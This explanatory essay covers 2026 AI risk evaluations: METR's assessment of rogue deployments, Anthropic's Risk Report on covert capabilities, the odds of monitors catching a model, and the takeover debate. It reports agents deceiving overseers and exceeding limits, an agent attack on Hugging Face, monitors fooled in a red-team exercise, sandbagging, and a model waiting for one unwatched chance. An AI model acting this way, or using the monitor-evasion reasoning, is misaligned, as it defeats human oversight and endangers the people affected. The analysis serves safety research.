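| Start a minimal rogue deployment | Plausible |
| Hide a large one from an active investigation by the company | Beyond their ability |
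| Keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down | Beyond their ability |

This is a partial inability argument, because METR accepted that agents might take the first step but denied that they could manage the later ones. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter that campaigns for federal oversight, interprets this to mean that the agents could not directly take over.

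#### Means

METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. Some of these programs would take a person weeks to recreate.

The agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding a program or looking for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. These weaknesses support METR's conclusion better than most failed proxy tasks would, because it's hard to see how agents could hide from investigators without stealth. But agents would need less stealth if nobody was investigating.

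#### Motive

METR could have ignored the agents' motives if the agents had been unable to start even a small rogue deployment. Because they plausibly could start one, METR looked at incidents that companies had reported publicly or disclosed privately, and at cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

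METR gave little weight to benchmarks of what models tend to do, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. The real incidents are better evidence because nobody designed them to produce a result, but they involved agents that could not have kept any power they gained.

#### Opportunity

To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company with access to its internal systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his instructions were to imagine he was an evil Claude and launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

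METR nevertheless concluded that this would be very hard for current models. The researcher could plan in private, while a model has to write its plans down. If the monitors had been able to read his notes, METR says, they would have caught him almost immediately.

This part of the argument doesn't depend on a model failing a test. METR concluded from what the companies told it about how their models work that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also measured how well the models did on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing, and tested how misleading their written reasoning could be.

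Even if models can't hide their plans, someone has to read them, and OpenAI's usual monitors were off when its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. In its conclusions about the later steps, METR assumes that the company is actively investigating or making a high-priority effort to shut the agents down. If the company doesn't notice the agents, or notices and does nothing, they have more time than METR assumes.

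#### How far to trust the finding

METR's bound holds only if the agents are weak in several ways at once, but the evidence for those weaknesses comes from sources that would probably not all be wrong for the same reason. This makes METR's conclusion more reliable than any of its test scores. For example, a bad scaffold could make an agent fail six benchmarks, but it wouldn't change the model's architecture or what employees see when they work with the agent.

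The terms of the assessment make it less reliable. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and left because it disliked what METR found. Companies could also redact private details, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged that the missing details mattered greatly to the conclusions about risk. METR says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need to stay on good terms with companies affected its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator depends more on this relationship than the company does on being evaluated.

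METR also expected its findings to become outdated quickly. It predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months, and it planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. According to Secure AI Now, METR also warned about collusion. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were cooperating in an attack that no person had ordered.

### Thirty-eight tasks and no upper bound

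In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR said it could not establish an upper bound from these results, and that it would need to build more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

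METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To measure it, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly everything, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR can only estimate by how much.

This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein warned people to take that uncertainty seriously. Opus 4.6 had solved all but five of the 19 longest tasks at least once. If one of those five had been faulty, a fifth of the remaining evidence of a limit would have been worthless.

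#### What METR used instead

METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this on past trends, a little extra information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

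When the tests can't show how capable a new model is, evaluators rely mostly on the trend across earlier models. If models have improved at a steady rate and the new one appears to roughly follow that trend, evaluators can estimate its ability from its predecessors'. But they cannot be sure it follows the trend unless they can measure its ability.

Cotra's forecasts illustrate the difficulty. In January 2026, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about five hours, and the trend since 2019 suggested that this would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster progress and guessed 24. Weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after its predecessor, was 12 hours. An increase from 5 hours to 12 in that time would mean doubling about every two months, compared with slightly less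 than twice a year under the old trend. But the estimate's range was 5.3 to 66 hours, which would also fit almost no improvement or nearly four doublings. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

A trend therefore gives evaluators a reasonable guess about what a model can do, but not an upper limit. METR acknowledged this and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

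METR's conclusion also covers less than it might seem to. Automating a research project "fully and reliably" is a demanding standard, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. Mythos 5 attacked real targets in the UK AI Security Institute's test the following month despite its poor judgement about research. The attack failed, but METR's conclusion about research gave no reason to predict that the model couldn't attempt it.

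### Failures that are harder to interpret

METR responded to saturated tests by making new ones. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an account in *MIT Technology Review*.

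Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because calibration requires knowing how long a person takes to do them. Cotra had already noted that METR more often estimated this time for its longest tasks instead of measuring it. A single human attempt at a month-long task costs a month's pay, and one person's time may not be typical. She also doubts that tasks of this length are fundamentally different from shorter ones, since many large software projects may be made up of smaller jobs. A model that can do each job and keep good records might then finish a project of almost any size.

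Models still fail at the open-ended tasks. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

These failures could support a new inability argument. An AI trying to take power over many months would have to judge which plans were promising, often without knowing for weeks whether it had chosen well. If models lack this kind of judgement, a long takeover is harder for them than evaluators would expect from their hacking scores.

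However, the new evidence is weaker than the old for tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers have improved models most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers and training can reward the good ones. They have had less success where good work is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Elicitation relies on the same kind of training, so evaluators are also worst at drawing out a model's ability on these tasks. If Carlsmith is right that models rarely manage to sandbag on work that people can check, a failure to hack a server after serious training is fairly trustworthy evidence that the model can't do it. But a dull proposal for a new test might be a model's best work or deliberately mediocre, and graders have no clear sign of success, such as a hidden string, to look for.

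So, as models pass the tests that people can check, evaluators increasingly have to rely on failures they can't verify.

### Whether a model could misbehave without anyone noticing

If evaluators can no longer show that a model lacks dangerous skills, they can try to show that it couldn't use them secretly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Axios reports that staff were using both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, so the argument matters even though Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

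The report's section on misalignment covers models that might use their position inside an organisation to do serious harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report's argument, lists eight pathways. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, tamper with its successors' training data, copy itself to outside computers, or run hidden inside Anthropic's systems.

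Anthropic's first claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people use to evaluate it and limit what it does. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without Anthropic noticing.

#### Why the claim matters so much

Anthropic uses the claim that a misaligned model would probably give itself away to justify treating a clean record as good evidence. If the claim is true, it is reassuring that nobody has caught such a model. The claim doesn't directly show that any harm is unlikely.

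Suppose Anthropic started with a 10% chance that a model was severely misaligned, and thought that a misaligned model with no covert skill would escape notice 5% of the time. After finding nothing, it could lower its estimate to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model could escape notice 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 9%.

If Anthropic were 90% sure that its models lacked covert skill, the chance that a misaligned model would escape notice would be 13.5%, and the final estimate would be about 1.5%. Two-thirds of that risk would come from the 10% chance that the models did have covert skill. Collecting a longer clean record would do little to reduce this part, because a skilled model could keep its record clean for longer too.

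The rest of the argument divides misalignment into three kinds. The risk from each kind depends roughly on how likely that kind is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the safeguards are to miss it.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Possible harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have already seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
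| Unknown and severe, only in some situations | Low, when combined with harm | Counted with likelihood | Low |

The middle row relies most on the first claim. Anthropic does not estimate how much harm such a model could do, and it is only somewhat confident that safeguards would stop it. Almost all the reassurance comes from the judgement that such misalignment is very unlikely, which depends largely on nobody having seen signs of it.

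Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, which it trained in similar ways and in which it found no severe, widespread misalignment. Weaker models were less likely to be able to hide misalignment, so their records are easier to trust, but Anthropic can learn less about Mythos 5 from them.

#### Many attempts, or one

The argument also covers safeguards against harm that people could reverse. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that monitors would be watching many of its attempts and would notice at least one, and that people could then act in time.

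The chance of catching a model depends heavily on how many attempts it makes. If monitors watch 80% of a model's actions and catch half of the bad ones they see, they have a 40% chance of catching any single attempt. They would catch at least one of ten independent attempts more than 99% of the time. A model that waited for a good opportunity and acted once would avoid detection 60% of the time, or more often if it could work out where the monitors were. The argument therefore works best against careless models, and part of being skilled at covert action is not being careless.

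Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately. It expects such harm to come mainly from a model copying itself outside the company or hiding inside it, and argues that people would probably stop the model in either case before it did damage.

#### How to test for hidden ability

Evaluators test a model's covert skill by having it do something while a monitor tries to catch it. They might give the model a harmless secret task alongside its normal work and count how often it finishes the task unnoticed. If models usually fail, that is evidence that they lack the skill. This conclusion depends on the same premises as any other inability argument, including good elicitation and a test that covers the ways a model might hide.

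A model that is good at acting covertly could also deliberately underperform on this test. A clean record can't rule that out, because the test is meant to show whether a clean record can be trusted. Architecture gives firmer grounds for trust, as long as models have to write down any long plan.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. And misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

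The guide also finds some of the supporting arguments weak. For example, Anthropic claims that its eight pathways are sufficient, but in the guide's view this amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard and could think of no others. The claim is the coverage premise again, which is as hard for Anthropic to prove as for anyone else.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. It later explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which were separate from the takeover tests. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

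Those incidents don't contradict the claim about covert skill, because people discovered them. They don't support it much either, because a list of discovered incidents can't show how many were missed.

#### What METR made of it

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows AI companies closely, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

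These two judgements are compatible, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. But reviewers who read only Anthropic's report could not check whether the models had covert skills, so their agreement that the risk is low does not confirm that the models lacked those skills. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on that claim.

METR had deeper access when it studied a separate danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In February, Anthropic called this risk very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support that claim. By August, models had saturated Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, and the company rated the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, noted less conviction behind that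 rating. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

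One disadvantage of replacing test scores with inside information is that other researchers can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see. They can repeat a test on a public model and discover a bad prompt, as Project Zero did with Meta's benchmark. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so.

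### What failures can't teach about an AI that could succeed

When evaluators can no longer show that a model is unable to do harm, they need evidence that it wouldn't do harm even if it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the available evidence can't settle whether it would. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can study an AI, correct it and survive their mistakes while it is still unable to take over. Once it is able to, people depend on it choosing not to, because nobody could stop it if it tried.

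All the evidence comes from before the AI has a real chance to take over. An AI that can't take over has little to gain from trying, so it may behave well whatever its goals are. Once it sees a real chance to succeed, the same goals may lead it to act differently, even if it wasn't lying earlier. Similarly, a shop assistant who has never held the keys to the safe may have no plan to steal from it, but the owner still can't know what he would do with the keys.

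This objection applies even to a model that tries its best in every test. Its failures may show exactly what it can't do yet, but they don't show how it will behave once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers would have to get that behavior right the first time, using methods they could have tested only on weaker systems.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, disagrees that there will be only one chance. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers see many failures before any could be catastrophic. Each failure gives people an opportunity to learn and improve their methods, though he accepts that they might waste those opportunities.

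Both sides can cite the events of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a real opportunity to harm a company and took it, so nobody had to guess from a simulation how they would behave. Afterwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all changed how they contained or monitored their models, much as Barak would hope. But the agents were trying to complete exercises, and none had a realistic chance of taking power that people couldn't take back. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the developers learned only how agents behave when they can still be stopped.

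The disagreement is partly about speed. If AI takes three years to go from causing small incidents to being capable of takeover, and developers need three months to learn from each incident, they have time for 12 rounds of learning, but only one if AI takes three months. According to Newsroom America, METR's November study claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI also doubled the pace at which dangerous abilities develop, and people learned no faster, 12 rounds would become six.

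But even 12 rounds would help only if an AI's behaviour with a small opportunity predicts its behaviour with a decisive one. That might be true of a model that breaks rules out of eagerness to finish a task, because developers could see the habit early and train it away. It's less likely to be true of a model that wants power and knows to wait.

A sound inability argument lets people avoid this dispute, because how an AI would behave if it could take over doesn't matter while it can't. Yudkowsky, Soares and Barak could all accept such an argument for a weak enough model, and the model's inability would protect people for as long as it lasted.

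METR's graded conclusions show how the protection companies get from agents' limited abilities can run out in stages. By early 2026, companies could no longer count on agents being unable to start a small rogue deployment, so METR had to consider whether agents would want to start one. Companies could still count on agents being unable to make a rogue deployment robust. If agents learn to hide a large operation, METR will have to rely on their motives for robust deployments too, using evidence from agents that could not have hidden one.

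While models can't deceive their overseers, people can learn something about their motives by watching them. A model that gained strong covert skills would be better able to carry out a rogue deployment, which would weaken the argument that it couldn't take over. Developers would then depend more on evidence that it wouldn't try to, but its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of this because it could be hiding its motives.
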